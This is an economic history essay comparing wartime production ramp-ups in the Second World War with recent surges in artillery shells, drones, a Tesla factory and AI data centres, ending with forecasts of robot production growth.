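Idle factory capacity is harder to measure than unemployment, but vehicle output gives some idea of it. American firms built 5.3 million cars and trucks in 1929, 1.3 million in 1932 and about 4.5 million in 1940. Judging by its 1929 output, the industry could have built nearly a fifth more vehicles in 1940 without a new factory. Britain and Germany each built fewer than half a million vehicles in 1938.

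The car industry's working plants were a larger reserve for war production than its idle ones. The industry made about 3.8 million passenger cars in 1941 and then stopped, which freed workers, floor space and steel but left the country without new cars. By 1944, according to *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization*, more than half of the labour force in manufacturing, mining and construction was working on military contracts.

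*Resource mobilization for World War II* (Harrison, 1988) compares how much of each country's extra war spending was covered by growth in total output. In the United States, real national product grew by about half between 1939 and 1944, which covered two thirds of the increase in war spending. Growth covered just over half of the increase in Britain and at most a third in Germany. The Soviet economy was already fully employed in 1940, and its output then fell by more than two fifths in two years as the German army advanced, so it could build more tanks only by cutting other production.

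### How fast each country grew

Raymond Goldsmith, who had worked at the War Production Board, valued every country's combat munitions at 1944 American prices. The output figures below are his, as Harrison reproduces them. The last column comes from curves in Harrison's later study, *Industrial mobilisation for World War II* (2000).

| Country | 1940 ($ billion) | 1942 | 1944 | Growth 1940–44 | Years to climb from 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling |
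|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.5 | 20 | 42 | 28 times | 2.4 |
| Soviet Union | 5 | 11.5 | 16 | 3.2 times | 3.3 |
| Britain | 3.5 | 9 | 11 | 3.1 times | 4.4 |
| Germany | 6 | 8.5 | 17 | 2.8 times | No usable fit |
| Japan | 1 | 3 | 6 | 6 times | Not estimated |

The 28-fold American increase owes a lot to its starting point, since the country had hardly any arms industry in 1940. Harrison's curves are less sensitive to this. He fitted each country's output to an S-shaped curve,

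y = k / (1 + e^(a + bt))

where y is output as a share of its wartime peak, t is time in years, k is the ceiling that output approaches, and b, a negative number, sets how steeply it climbs. Output is at 10 percent of the ceiling when e^(a + bt) equals 9, and at 90 percent when it equals 1/9. The climb between the two therefore takes ln 81 / |b| years, or about 4.4 / |b|.

By this measure the United States was the fastest, but only by a year or two. Britain in the First World War needed 2.8 years, although that estimate rests on only five annual figures. Harrison says the differences between these countries are not great and Germany is the exception.

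Britain also moved its economy to war faster than the United States did. Military spending rose from 16 percent of British national income in 1939 to 55 percent in 1941. The American share, leaving out supplies sent to allies, rose from 13 percent in 1941 to 47 percent in 1943. The United States was unusual mainly in its size and in how much its total output could still grow.

### Soviet tanks after the evacuation

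The Soviet Union is the strongest case of fast production without slack. After Germany invaded in June 1941, the Soviets moved more than 1,500 industrial plants east by rail. The Kharkov tank works moved to Nizhny Tagil in the Urals that autumn and assembled its first tanks there in December, largely from parts brought by train.

| Output | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
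| Soviet tanks and self-propelled guns | 2,800 | 6,600 | 24,700 | 24,000 | 29,000 |
| German tanks and self-propelled guns | 2,200 | 3,800 | 6,200 | 10,700 | 18,300 |
| Soviet combat aircraft | 8,300 | 12,400 | 21,700 | 29,900 | 33,200 |
| German combat aircraft | 6,600 | 8,400 | 11,600 | 19,300 | 34,100 |

These figures, from Harrison's 2000 study, show Soviet tank output almost quadrupling in 1942 and then levelling off. Growth rates averaged over several years don't show this pattern. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, which uses the war as a precedent, Denain and Rivière (2026) find that Soviet tank output grew by a factor of 1.32 per year before the war's demand shock and 1.91 per year after it. For American tanks, the factors are 2.57 and 4.47.

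A relocated plant avoids most of the capacity delays that held up Willow Run, because the tools already exist, the design is finished, and some of the workers know the job. The Soviet Union had also prepared for a long war. Harrison, in his chapter of Broadberry and Harrison's collection *The Economics of the Second World War* (2020), reports that the number of Soviet defence plants and research establishments doubled in the five years to 1940. Civilian factories had been taking defence subcontracts, so many could convert quickly.

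Harrison attributes the Soviet lead over Germany mainly to mass production of a few simple types of weapon. Soviet industry had about as many workers as German industry, but before the war each Soviet worker produced at most 80 percent as much as a German worker, and perhaps less than 40 percent. Soviet commanders accepted rugged, uniform weapons that factories could make in long runs. Eight factories built three quarters of all Soviet wartime aircraft.

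Mobilization put an extreme strain on the economy. By the end of 1941 the arms plants were working, but Harrison describes the rest of the economy as "an utter shambles", short of steel, coal, electricity and food. In 1942 the war took about two thirds of the country's output, and he doubts the country could have sustained that level for more than a year.

### Speer and the German figures

Albert Speer, Hitler's architect, became armaments minister in February 1942. His ministry's index of arms output more than tripled by July 1944, despite Allied bombing. By rough estimates, the workforce grew by only 30 percent, so output per worker seemed to have more than doubled. Historians long credited this gain to Speer's reforms, which cut the number of weapon types, limited design changes and made firms share their methods.

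Budraß, Scherner and Streb (2005), in *Demystifying the German "armament miracle" during World War II*, argue that the index exaggerates the rise. The ministry chose the first two months of 1942 as its base because output was low then. It also counted repaired aircraft, as well as weapons made in occupied countries, which the workforce estimates didn't cover. Arms output in occupied Poland alone nearly quadrupled. They also find, from audits of seven German aircraft firms, that most of the gain in labour productivity came before 1942. Scherner and Streb (2016), in *The Mirage of the German Armament Miracle in World War II*, revised the figures for the whole arms industry and found no break in the trend when Speer took over.

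If Speer's reforms didn't cause the rise, earlier investment is the obvious alternative explanation. According to Richard Overy's chapter in the Broadberry and Harrison collection, two thirds of German industrial investment in 1939 went into war-related projects. American aircraft plants took 31 months on average to reach full operation. At that pace, German factories begun in 1939 and 1940 would have reached full operation between mid-1941 and mid-1943, regardless of who was minister.

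Overy accepts that the investment was large, but thinks this makes the low output of 1940 and 1941 harder to explain. Output per worker in German munitions fell by a quarter between 1939 and 1941, and Britain made more of most weapons from a smaller economy. He blames disorganized allocation and an army that wanted many specialized weapons and kept changing them. In January 1944 Germany was still producing 42 types of aircraft and 26 types of artillery, while the Soviet Union produced 18 types of aircraft and 5 of artillery. Speer then cut the German numbers to 5 types of aircraft and 8 of artillery.

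The evidence against a production miracle in 1942 is strong, especially for aircraft, but the evidence against any organizational gain is weaker. Aircraft output rose by more than three quarters in 1944 as the number of types fell sharply, though part of that increase came from building small fighters instead of bombers. After building its capacity, Germany probably took two or three years to organize production well enough to use it, and Speer received credit for the end of a process that had started before him.

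### Britain and Japan

Lord Beaverbrook became Britain's Minister of Aircraft Production in May 1940, just before the Battle of Britain, and people credited him with "magical" results. Harrison doubts that he mattered as much as the factories, aircraft types and production programs he inherited, and suggests that he may have disrupted other industries by taking their supplies. As with Speer, output under the new minister came largely from decisions made years earlier.

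British munitions output stopped growing in 1943, mostly because the country was running out of people. By then 45 percent of the workforce was in the armed forces or war industry, compared with 35 percent in the United States. Harrison estimates that Britain needed about one arms worker and two civilian workers to support each soldier. Recruiting more soldiers would therefore have left either the army without weapons or the workers without necessities, a limit that American mobilization never came near.

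Japan's shipyards are a useful comparison with the American yards that built Liberty ships, because they sped up with less equipment per worker. Okazaki's *Planning Mass Production of Merchant Ships in Japan during the Pacific War* reports that merchant ship output rose from 241,000 gross tons in 1941 to 1.73 million in 1944, about seven times as much. Gross tons measure a ship's enclosed volume, so they can't be compared directly with the deadweight tons in the American figures. In 1942 the navy took over the planning of all large merchant ships. It assigned each yard one or two standard types and tracked every ship on a bar chart from keel laying to completion.

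At Mitsubishi's Nagasaki yard, the time to build a ship fell by more than half. Labour productivity rose sharply from 1942, even though capital per worker was falling and the workforce was becoming less skilled. Okazaki credits welding, building in large blocks and many small improvements on the shop floor. This supports the view that better methods can cut both labour hours and build time without more capital per worker, although the later standard ships were also simpler, slower and less durable.

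The program still fell far short of its goals. The navy's chart of April 1944 called for 2.55 million gross tons that fiscal year, and frequent revisions disrupted the yards that the charts were meant to coordinate. Aircraft plants depended on parts suppliers similar to Ford's subcontractors. Mitsubishi expanded its output largely by recruiting more suppliers over a wider area, and production collapsed when bombing and an earthquake destroyed the supplier network.

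### The war that ended too soon

The United States entered the First World War on 6 April 1917 with a tiny aircraft industry and no combat aircraft fit for the front. It planned to build about 22,600 aircraft. By the armistice on 11 November 1918, its factories had delivered fewer than 12,000, mostly trainers. The DH-4, the only American-built type that fought in significant numbers, was a British design that did not reach the front until August 1918. American squadrons flew mainly French aircraft.

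Engine production went better. A government team designed the Liberty aircraft engine in the summer of 1917, and car makers and other firms had built more than 13,000 by the armistice. As with aluminium and gears in the Second World War, a program could succeed with one component and still miss its target for the finished product.

Hog Island, a shipyard on marshland near Philadelphia, is the other famous disappointment. The government ordered it in September 1917, with 50 building ways, to assemble freighters from steel parts that other factories had cut and punched. Workers laid the first keel in February 1918 and launched the ship, the *Quistconck*, in August. The yard delivered it in early December, about three weeks after the armistice, so none of the 122 ships the yard completed by 1921 served in the war.

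The First World War yard at Hog Island was hardly slower to start delivering ships than the most praised yards of the Second World War. It delivered its first ship, the *Quistconck*, less than 15 months after the contract, while Calship delivered its first Liberty ship less than 14 months after construction of the yard began. The *Quistconck* took about 290 days from keel laying to delivery, and Calship's first Liberty took 273. The main difference was that the Second World War lasted long enough for the new yards to improve.

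The same is true, though less clearly, of the whole mobilization. Roosevelt asked for 50,000 planes a year almost 19 months before Pearl Harbor, about as long as the United States fought in the First World War. Field (2025) calculates in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* that barely 5 percent of real American defence spending between 1940 and the end of the war had occurred by December 1941. If the war had ended that month, people might remember the American mobilization as another program that arrived too late.

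Preparation mattered as well. The United States finished roughly 25,000 aircraft before Pearl Harbor, about one in twelve of those it built in the Second World War and twice its 1917–18 total. The country had usable designs by 1940, and foreign orders had already enlarged its factories. In 1917 it had to copy foreign aircraft, build an industry and train its managers all at once.

Britain's experience suggests the same about time. It began the First World War with a policy of "business as usual" and created a Ministry of Munitions only in June 1915, but it then had more than three years to expand. Stephen Broadberry, in the Broadberry and Harrison collection, describes how officials applied the lessons of that war in the Second. They had 50 million ration books ready when it began in September 1939. British real output peaked at 27 percent above its prewar level in the Second World War, against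 13 percent in the First. Part of that difference presumably reflects the unemployment of the 1930s rather than better planning.

### What people went without

Countries freed resources for weapons partly by consuming less. Consumption fell from 79 percent of British output in 1938 to 52 percent in 1943. Overy puts German consumption per head in 1942 at 75 percent of its 1938 level, and the British figure at 87 percent.

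Historians disagree about whether American household consumption rose during the war. Harrison wrote in 1988 that it kept rising, while Price Fishback, in the Broadberry and Harrison collection, finds that output and employment grew but consumption did not. The answer depends heavily on how prices are measured. Official prices were controlled, so they understate how scarce goods had become, and no price index properly accounts for goods that nobody could buy, such as cars.

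Whatever the total, large parts of civilian production stopped. Americans began about 700,000 new houses in 1941 and about 140,000 in 1944. This affects how to interpret the shipyard and pipeline records, because builders got steel quickly only when other users went without it.

### Did manufacturing become less productive?

The economist Alexander Field argues that American manufacturing as a whole became less productive, despite the improvements in wartime factories. He compares total factor productivity in 1941, when most of the economy was still on a peacetime footing, with 1948, giving growth in capital a weight of 0.3 and growth in labour 0.7. Manufacturing capital, including plants the government had paid for, grew by 6.75 percent a year. At that weight, output had to grow by 2 percent a year just to match the extra capital, before counting any extra labour, and it didn't grow enough.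 Productivity fell by 1.4 percent a year, or about 9 percent over the period, after rising by about 3 percent a year between 1929 and 1941. For 1941 to 1945, Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, finds a fall of 5.1 percent a year.

Field gives two main reasons. The war forced factories to switch suddenly to goods they had never made, and later to switch back. From 1942, shortages also led firms to hoard materials, and production kept stopping and starting. He adds that most of what workers learned applied only to products the country soon stopped making. Other buildups look similar. American manufacturing workers produced less in 1919 than in 1914, according to a 1946 government study that he cites.

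The economist Robert Gordon, whose history of American growth appeared in 2016, holds the more traditional view. According to Field, Gordon argues that mobilization between 1942 and 1945 laid the foundations for postwar growth in output and productivity. Gordon emphasizes what factories learned under pressure, and the new plants and machine tools that the government bought and private firms kept using.

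Large gains in single plants don't show that the industry as a whole became more efficient. Suppose half the workers in an industry producing 100 units an hour per worker move to new plants, where output per worker starts at 40 and climbs to 80. Each new plant has doubled its productivity, but if the old plants stay at 100, the industry average has fallen to 90.

Changing products has a similar effect. Field imagines an economy that builds B-24s, stops to retool, and then builds B-29s, which cost about three times as much on average. The hours below are invented to show that the result depends on how the two bombers are compared.

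| Aircraft | Hours to build it | Hours per B-24 equivalent, if a B-29 is worth three B-24s | If a B-29 is worth two |
|---|---|---|---|
| First B-24 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Last B-24 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| First B-29 | 300,000 | 100,000 | 150,000 |
| Last B-29 | 90,000 | 30,000 | 45,000 |

Hours per bomber fall by 70 percent in both the B-24 run and the B-29 run that follows it. If a B-29 is worth three B-24s, the second run only brings productivity back to its level at the end of the first. If it is worth two, the economy ends up needing 50 percent more hours for the same bombing capacity. Market prices can't show which value is right, because only the government bought bombers.

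This problem makes Field's figures for single war years fragile. Munitions were about 40 percent of manufacturing output in 1944, and he adjusts their value for inflation using consumer prices. The alternatives aren't obviously better. Wartime statisticians assumed munitions prices were flat, and more than half of the Federal Reserve's index of industrial production in 1944 came from hours worked, marked up for assumed productivity gains. A modern price index shows munitions prices falling, which makes wartime output look larger. This may help explain why the Broadberry and Harrison collection shows American output growing by 72 percent between 1940 and 1945, while the older series that Harrison used in 1988 rises by 41 percent between 1940 and 1944.

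The comparison of 1941 with 1948 is firmer because both years had mostly civilian output. It still counts war plants that were poorly suited to peacetime production. Including them lowers measured productivity in 1948, but doesn't show that they were used inefficiently in 1944. The comparison is therefore better evidence against Gordon's claim of lasting gains than a measure of how efficient the war effort was.

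How long the gains lasted probably depended on what a country made after the war. American yards and bomber plants lost most of their customers in 1945. According to a history that Okazaki cites, the welding and block building that Japanese yards adopted during the war became a basis for the country's postwar shipbuilding industry.

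## Recent production surges: artillery shells, drones, a car factory and AI data centres

During wartime mobilization, governments could order car production to stop. Since 2019, several industries have tried to expand quickly without that power behind them and with longer supply chains. Artillery shells are the closest match to the wartime programs, because governments had money and a deadline, and the product is old and fairly simple.

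### American shells: the goal of 100,000 a month

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, American industry was making about 14,000 rounds a month for the 155 mm howitzer, the standard Western field gun. The Army then raised its target and repeatedly moved the deadline for meeting it.

| Period | Target or forecast | Rounds made per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | – | 14,000 |
| 2023 | 80,000, then 100,000, by 2025 | over 28,000 |
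| 2024 | 70,000–80,000 by the end of the year | – |
| 2025 | 100,000 by October, then by mid-2026 | 40,000 |
| March 2026 | – | 36,000 |
| July 2026 | – | 36,000 |

Shephard Media's *US Army is close to producing 80,000 155mm shells per month* gives the 2023 output and the 2024 forecast. Defense Daily's *DoD On Track To Build 100,000 155mm Artillery Rounds Per Month* gives the higher target, and its *Army’s Goal To Build 100,000 155mm Rounds Per Month Delayed To Mid-2026* gives the 2025 output and the delay. The official account is *Evaluation of the DoW’s Capability and Capacity to Produce 155-Millimeter Artillery Ammunition* (2026), by the Office of Inspector General of the Department of War (DoW), as the Pentagon now calls itself. The report's figures for 2022 and March 2026 are quoted here from Altman's *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts* (2026). The Army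 confirmed in July that output was still 36,000 shells a month, according to Portal Obronny's *USA wydały miliardy na amunicję. Produkcja 155 mm wciąż daleko od celu*.

Output grew 2.6-fold in four years, or about 1.27-fold a year. American munitions output as a whole grew 28-fold between 1940 and 1944, or about 2.3-fold a year. The gap is weak evidence of how fast output could expand, since the United States in 2022 was at peace, had few idle workers and was not converting other industries. It does show how far money and relaxed rules raised output in an ordinary economy.

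A complete round needs a steel body filled with explosive, a fuze, a primer and a propellant charge, and different plants often make them. Monthly output is therefore at most

rounds = min(bodies, filling capacity, fuzes, primers, propellant charges)

so doubling one term does nothing if another is smaller. The inspector general named the steel bodies as the limit on reaching 100,000. But in March 2026 two plants were making enough bodies for 46,000 rounds a month, according to Task & Purpose, and the country finished only 36,000. Either a later step was holding output back that month, or the extra bodies were still on their way through the system.

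The Army had also missed its goal for filling and packing shells. According to *The U.S. Army and Day & Zimmermann inaugurate new artillery load, assemble* (Chambers, 2026), it has since opened a plant in Parsons, Kansas, that cost the Army $36 million and can fill 12,000 shells a month at full capacity. With this plant, another in Arkansas and a modernized one in Iowa, the Army expects to be able to fill 140,000 a month by December 2027. Making shell bodies takes far more capital than filling them. The Kansas plant cost about $3,000 per shell of monthly capacity, while the planned cost of the new body plant in Mesquite, Texas, is almost $16,000 per shell.

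### The plant that made no shells

The Army gave General Dynamics the first contract for the Mesquite plant in November 2022, nine months after the invasion, and the plant opened 18 months later, in May 2024. The average wartime aircraft plant took the same time to go from the start of construction to its first acceptable aircraft. By March 2026 the Army had spent $469 million on Mesquite, and the plant had still not made a single shell body that met the contract. The Army now puts the total at $533 million.

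ProPublica based its account on company documents and interviews with 36 current and former staff of General Dynamics, the Army and other parts of the government. General Dynamics could have copied its century-old plant in Scranton, Pennsylvania, which shapes very hot steel in forging presses. Instead, it proposed a line from a Turkish company, Repkon, that added a step called flow-forming, in which a machine spins the metal and rolls it out. The line was already available, and Army officials expected adapting it to be faster than ordering new machines.

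Repkon had designed the line for the M107, a shell from 1958. The Army wanted the M795, a longer, heavier shell made of a different steel, which the line had never produced. Repkon would not let the Army or General Dynamics inspect lines running elsewhere, citing its customers' privacy. The Army ordered three lines anyway. Congress had made that easier in December 2022 by waiving competitive bidding and the limits on starting work before a contract had final terms.

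Workers told ProPublica that the presses misshaped nearly every shell, the flow-forming machines cracked the steel, and oil-soaked robot arms kept catching fire. The plant missed its first acceptance test in April 2024, and in August 2025 the Army stopped work on two of the three lines. General Dynamics calls ProPublica's account false and misleading but has not said which facts are wrong. The inspector general's finding that the plant had produced no acceptable shell bodies doesn't depend on those interviews.

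General Dynamics is putting in $200 million of its own money and replacing most of the Repkon equipment with traditional machines like those at Scranton. It has also hired a three-year-old company, Deterrence, to add AI to the plant. It expects to start production in 2027. The planned rate has fallen from 30,000 bodies a month to 20,000, and other suppliers will probably add the missing 9,000 or so only by the end of 2028.

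Mesquite was another case of concurrency, like the B-29, but its faults were harder to fix. Mechanics at a modification centre could repair a bomber that left the factory with faults, whereas a cracked shell body is scrap. Money and waived rules had shortened the contracting, an organizational delay. The remaining delay was a process delay, finding out whether this line could shape this steel, and the Army lengthened it by paying for all three lines before anyone had proved one. The shortcut probably lost more time than it saved, since traditional machines would have been running by the end of 2025 even if they had taken three years to arrive.

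Still, the Mesquite plant accounts for less than half of the shortfall. Output in March was 64,000 rounds a month below the goal, and the plant was supposed to supply bodies for 30,000. An Army spokesman blamed supply chains and raw materials for the slower ramp-up elsewhere. Explosives are one of the longer delays. The Army has awarded $435 million, again without competition, to Repkon's American offshoot (now called Paligen) to set up a factory for TNT, the main filling of these shells. This capacity delay will last until the factory works.

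### Europe: large plans and untested shells

European Union industry could make 300,000 to 400,000 shells a year at the start of the invasion of Ukraine, according to Radio Svoboda's *НАТО наростить виробництво артилерійських снарядів до 4 мільйонів на рік*. In 2023 the EU promised Ukraine a million shells within a year but missed the deadline. In May 2023 the European Commission proposed spending €500 million to relieve production bottlenecks by 2025, according to OSW's *ASAP* (2023). The EU later set a target of two million shells a year by the end of 2025.

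European officials usually quote capacity, which is easier to raise than output. In July 2026 NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, forecast that the alliance would be able to make about four million shells a year in 2027, nearly twice as many as in 2025. That implies little more than two million in 2025 for all of NATO, including the United States and Turkey. The EU probably fell short of two million on its own, unless NATO and the EU count shells differently.

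The difference between capacity and output is clearest at Unterlüß in northern Germany, where Rheinmetall, the largest German arms company, opened a shell plant on 27 August 2025. The company says it built the plant in 15 months. Volný's *Němci postavili obří továrnu na dělostřelecké granáty za rekordních 15 měsíců* repeats that figure but dates the first digging to February 2024, which gives a build time of 18 months, the same as Mesquite. The plant was meant to make 140,000 shells in 2026 and 350,000 in 2027.

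Unterlüß made its first delivery to Ukraine in July 2026, almost 11 months after the plant opened. In November, Rheinmetall's chief executive told investors that the company could not sell about 80,000 rounds there because a pilot lot had slipped into 2027, according to MarketBeat's *Rheinmetall Cuts 2030 Revenue Target as Project Delays and Naval Cancellation Bite*. That is more than half of the plant's planned output for the year. Anews' *Germanys Rheinmetall cuts 2030 sales target after defense project setbacks* (2026) attributes part of the company's caution to delays in acceptance tests. This kind of wait is mostly a process delay, although better scheduling of test ranges and inspectors might shorten it. Armies in the Second World War would presumably have accepted more of the risk.

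Propellant supply is delaying the expansion of shell production. Rheinmetall plans to more than double powder production at its plant in Aschau, Bavaria, to about 4,200 tonnes a year, but not until 2028, according to XTB's *Technical analysis 🔼 Is Rheinmetall testing the upper boundary of its descending channel?* (2026), a broker's note. The company has also cut its planned capacity from as many as 1.5 million shells a year to between 1 and 1.1 million. The cut is partly deliberate, since the company now expects to make mostly long-range shells, which sell for more, and it avoids building another powder plant.

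Governments have also been slow to order. On 12 November 2026, more than four and a half years into the war, France told KNDS to raise one plant's output from 60,000 to 150,000 shells a year by 2029, according to Großwald's *France Orders KNDS to Raise 155mm Shell Output to 150,000 a Year* (2026). Earlier orders would have removed much of that wait. But orders and urgency aren't always enough. GAU's *Rheinmetall’s planned 155 mm factory in Ukraine faces shutdown* (2026) reports that Rheinmetall's project in Ukraine has gone more than two and a half years without making a shell.

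Denain and Rivière, who use cases like these to forecast robot output, estimate that combined American and European shell production went from not growing to growing 1.7-fold a year. Europe's declared capacity grew at about that rate up to January 2024, when the Commission put it at a million shells a year. American output grew much more slowly over the whole four years, so 1.7 probably describes the early surge, or capacity, better than deliveries.

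### Drones from workshops

Ukraine's drone makers expanded much faster than the shell plants. They mostly make first-person-view (FPV) drones, small quadcopters that a pilot steers through a camera feed, usually into a target. Ukrainian officials reported a few thousand FPV drones in 2022, roughly 300,000 in 2023, and about two million drones of all types in 2024. For 2025, the defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million FPV drones. These figures are rough because officials switch between counting deliveries, contracts and capacity.

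Denain and Rivière describe an industry that grew from artisan workshops, which at first had no factories behind them, to over two million drones a year. This was possible mostly because FPV drones are simple to assemble from parts that the hobby and consumer industries, mainly in China, were already making in large numbers. Each drone consists of a frame, four motors with propellers, a battery, a camera, a radio and some electronics, which workers can put together at benches with soldering irons.

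Suppose assembly and testing take three hours per drone, a figure invented for illustration. Two million drones would then take six million hours, or about 3,000 people working full time for a year. Five hundred workshops of six people each could do it. Each workshop can start as soon as it has parts, and one that fails doesn't hold up the others. A shell plant can't start that small, because its smallest useful unit includes a forging press.

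Funding often limited production before capacity did. In October 2024 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine could make four million drones a year, but the state had contracted for only 1.5 million. With more money, production would have been delayed by a lack of capacity to make parts. Ukraine depended on Chinese suppliers, whose government could restrict exports, and Denain and Rivière expect that propellers and possibly chips will eventually limit world output.

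Their growth figure for drones, 1.32-fold a year after the invasion, looks oddly low beside the jump in Ukraine. They label it world FPV production, but it is close to their estimate for the whole drone market, which has been doubling every 33 months, or growing 1.29-fold a year. Civilian drones probably dominate the figure and hide the wartime surge, so it shouldn't count as evidence that drone production rose more slowly than shell production.

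### Tesla's Shanghai factory

The best-known fast factory of recent years is Tesla's car plant in Shanghai. Its build time is reported both as 168 days of construction and as about eight months from groundbreaking to trial production. These figures nearly match, because the 168 appear to be working days, counted from the permits to a finished plant. At five working days a week, that is almost 34 weeks, or just under eight months, and public holidays would lengthen it slightly.

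Either figure leaves out the preparation and the early deliveries:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2018 | Tesla signs an agreement with the Shanghai government |
| January 2019 | Tesla breaks ground |
| Autumn 2019 | Trial production |
| End of December 2019 | Tesla hands over the first cars, to employees |

The lead time from the agreement to the first cars was therefore nearly 18 months. Tesla also had important advantages, because it already had a finished design from building the same car in California and could import many of the parts at first. Its wartime counterpart is a plant that copied a working line, unlike Willow Run, where Ford had to redo the bomber's drawings.

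Denain and Rivière estimate that a new factory in China usually takes 10 to 12 months to build, and six to nine at the fastest, compared with two years or more in most Western countries. Refitting an existing Western plant is quicker than building a new one. Ford converted a three-million-square-foot plant in Louisville, Kentucky, from petrol to electric vehicles in eight to 10 months, and Denain and Rivière expect a full refit of an American assembly plant to take six to 10 months. Wartime aircraft plants took an average of 28 months to switch to another type of aircraft, but that average is measured to full operation, so it isn't directly comparable with the refit times.

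Machinery can't explain a gap of two to four times between China and the West, because Western firms can buy much the same machines. Tesla's plant near Berlin helps to separate the causes, because the same company was building a similar car there. Tesla began clearing the site in February 2020 and delivered its first cars there in March 2022, about 25 months later. It had been building test cars for months when the state of Brandenburg gave final environmental approval that March.

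The pandemic and Tesla's changes to its own plans caused some of Berlin's extra time, so the approval process didn't cause all of it. In Shanghai, the remaining delay was mostly installing and adjusting equipment, a process delay that crews can shorten by working on many stations at once. Near Berlin, a good part of the delay was organizational, though residents who objected to the plant's water use did not see it as waste.

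### What xAI built in 122 days

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, announced in September 2024 that it had brought its Colossus cluster of 100,000 Nvidia chips online in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days from start to finish. Nvidia said that training began 19 days after the first rack of equipment reached the floor, and that systems of this size usually take many months or years.

In 122 days, crews fitted cooling, cabling, networking and racks into a former Electrolux appliance factory and got 100,000 chips to work together. That is very fast, but the building already existed, and the company could draw on chip orders already placed instead of waiting in the queue. The company still had no permanent power supply at the end of that period.

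Servers with these chips draw roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, so the full cluster needed about 140 megawatts. The site reportedly had about eight megawatts from the local grid at first, enough for perhaps 6,000 chips. xAI made up much of the difference with gas turbines on trailers. The regional power authority approved 150 megawatts of grid supply only in November 2024, and the county issued an air permit for 15 turbines in July 2025, after environmental groups had protested for months about turbines running without one.

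The *Robert E. Peary* is a fair comparison, because its yard had also done much of the work before the measured build time began. Unlike the yard's preparation, xAI's shortcuts, an empty factory and trailer-mounted turbines, were available to other buyers. Such shortcuts can save a year or more, as long as few others want them at the same time.

### The queue for power

A new site can open only when its slowest requirement arrives, so with work going on in parallel

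lead time = max(building, chips, power equipment, grid connection, approvals)

Suppose a data centre developer must wait 12 months for the building, nine for chips, 30 for transformers and 48 for a grid connection, all starting at once. The site opens after 48 months, even if the building takes only four. If the developer can rent turbines and smaller electrical equipment within six months, the site opens after 12, and faster construction would then bring the opening forward. This is why companies pay so much for temporary power.

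Those waits were already long in 2025. Three companies dominate the market for large gas turbines, and by late 2025 one of them, GE Vernova, had little of its output through 2028 left to sell. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large power transformer at 128 weeks in mid-2025. SK Hynix, a leading supplier of the stacked memory in AI chips, said in October 2025 that it had sold all of its 2026 output. All three delays come from limited manufacturing capacity. The manufacturers can expand, but they need new factories and trained workers, and some are reluctant to build for a peak in demand because earlier booms ended badly.

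In 2024 the Virginia utility Dominion told developers that its largest new customers might wait up to seven years for a grid connection. Part of such a wait is paperwork. Engineers study applications in sequence, and many are speculative, with one developer applying in several places for a data centre it will build once. These duplicate applications resemble the inflated aluminium orders of 1942, and a utility could remove some of this delay by demanding deposits or rationing capacity firmly. The rest of the wait is the time it takes to build power lines and substations, which need the same scarce transformers.

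Local approval has become a larger obstacle as sites have grown, because residents object to noise, water use and higher electricity bills. In August 2026 Texas, which had a reputation for connecting large customers quickly, ordered a pause on grid approvals for data centres. This is an organizational delay that officials could end in a day. But if Texas lacks the power stations to supply everyone who has applied, applicants would still have to wait for turbines.

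## Growth forecasts: how much build time matters to an automated economy

Waits for transformers and grid connections delay one site at a time. In an economy where machines build more machines, the same waits would slow overall growth, because a factory under construction can't help build the next one.

Forecasters have used two methods to estimate how fast an automated economy could grow. Denain and Rivière, writing for the research organization Epoch AI, measure how much past surges in demand sped up production and apply the same acceleration to robot production. Forethought and Damon Binder, a senior researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimate how quickly capital could reproduce itself if production needed no human workers.

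### Six surges in demand

Denain and Rivière compare how fast output grew before and after a sudden rise in demand. They express growth as an annual multiplier m, so m = 1.25 means output rose by a quarter each year. The doubling times in the table are ln 2 / ln m years.

| Case | Multiplier before | Multiplier after | After ÷ before | Doubling time before | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
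| US fighters, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 3.1 years | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 | 9 months | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 | 2.5 years | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 | 4.65 | 4.7 | No growth | 5 months |
| FPV drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 | 6.6 years | 2.5 years |
| US and EU shells, war in Ukraine | about 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 | No growth | 16 months |

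Denain and Rivière conclude from the cases they call most comparable that a demand shock multiplies annual growth by 1.4 to 2.2. Rubber is far above that range and drones are below it. There are reasons to exclude both, since the rubber industry started from almost nothing and counting civilian drones probably hides the wartime surge. But that leaves only four cases, and the figure for shells is probably a better measure of declared capacity than of deliveries.

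A ratio of 2.2 does not mean that output doubles 2.2 times as fast. American fighter output went from doubling every 3.1 years to doubling every eight months, more than four times as fast. For American tanks, which were already doubling every nine months, a ratio of 1.7 shortened the doubling time by only three months. Using the ratio as a forecasting rule therefore assumes that a shock speeds up growth much more for slow-growing products than for fast-growing ones, and six cases are too few to test that assumption.

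For robots, Denain and Rivière get doubling times of 10 to 16 months for mature types, such as factory arms and drones, and 5 to 8 months for four-legged robots. Multiplying each mature type's recent growth by 1.4 and 2.2 gives a wider range, from about 8 months for drones (at 2.2) to 20 months for arms (at 1.4).

### Robots by the end of 2030

Their main scenario assumes that current trends continue until the end of 2027, when robots become able to do most manual work and demand becomes almost unlimited. They forecast the yearly production rate three years later, first from the past surges and then from the factories and parts that robots need.

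| Robot | Made in 2025 | 2030 rate, from past surges | 2030 rate, "clearly achievable" | 2030 rate, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 10–30 million | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 15–60 million | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Drones | 16 million | 150–600 million | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |

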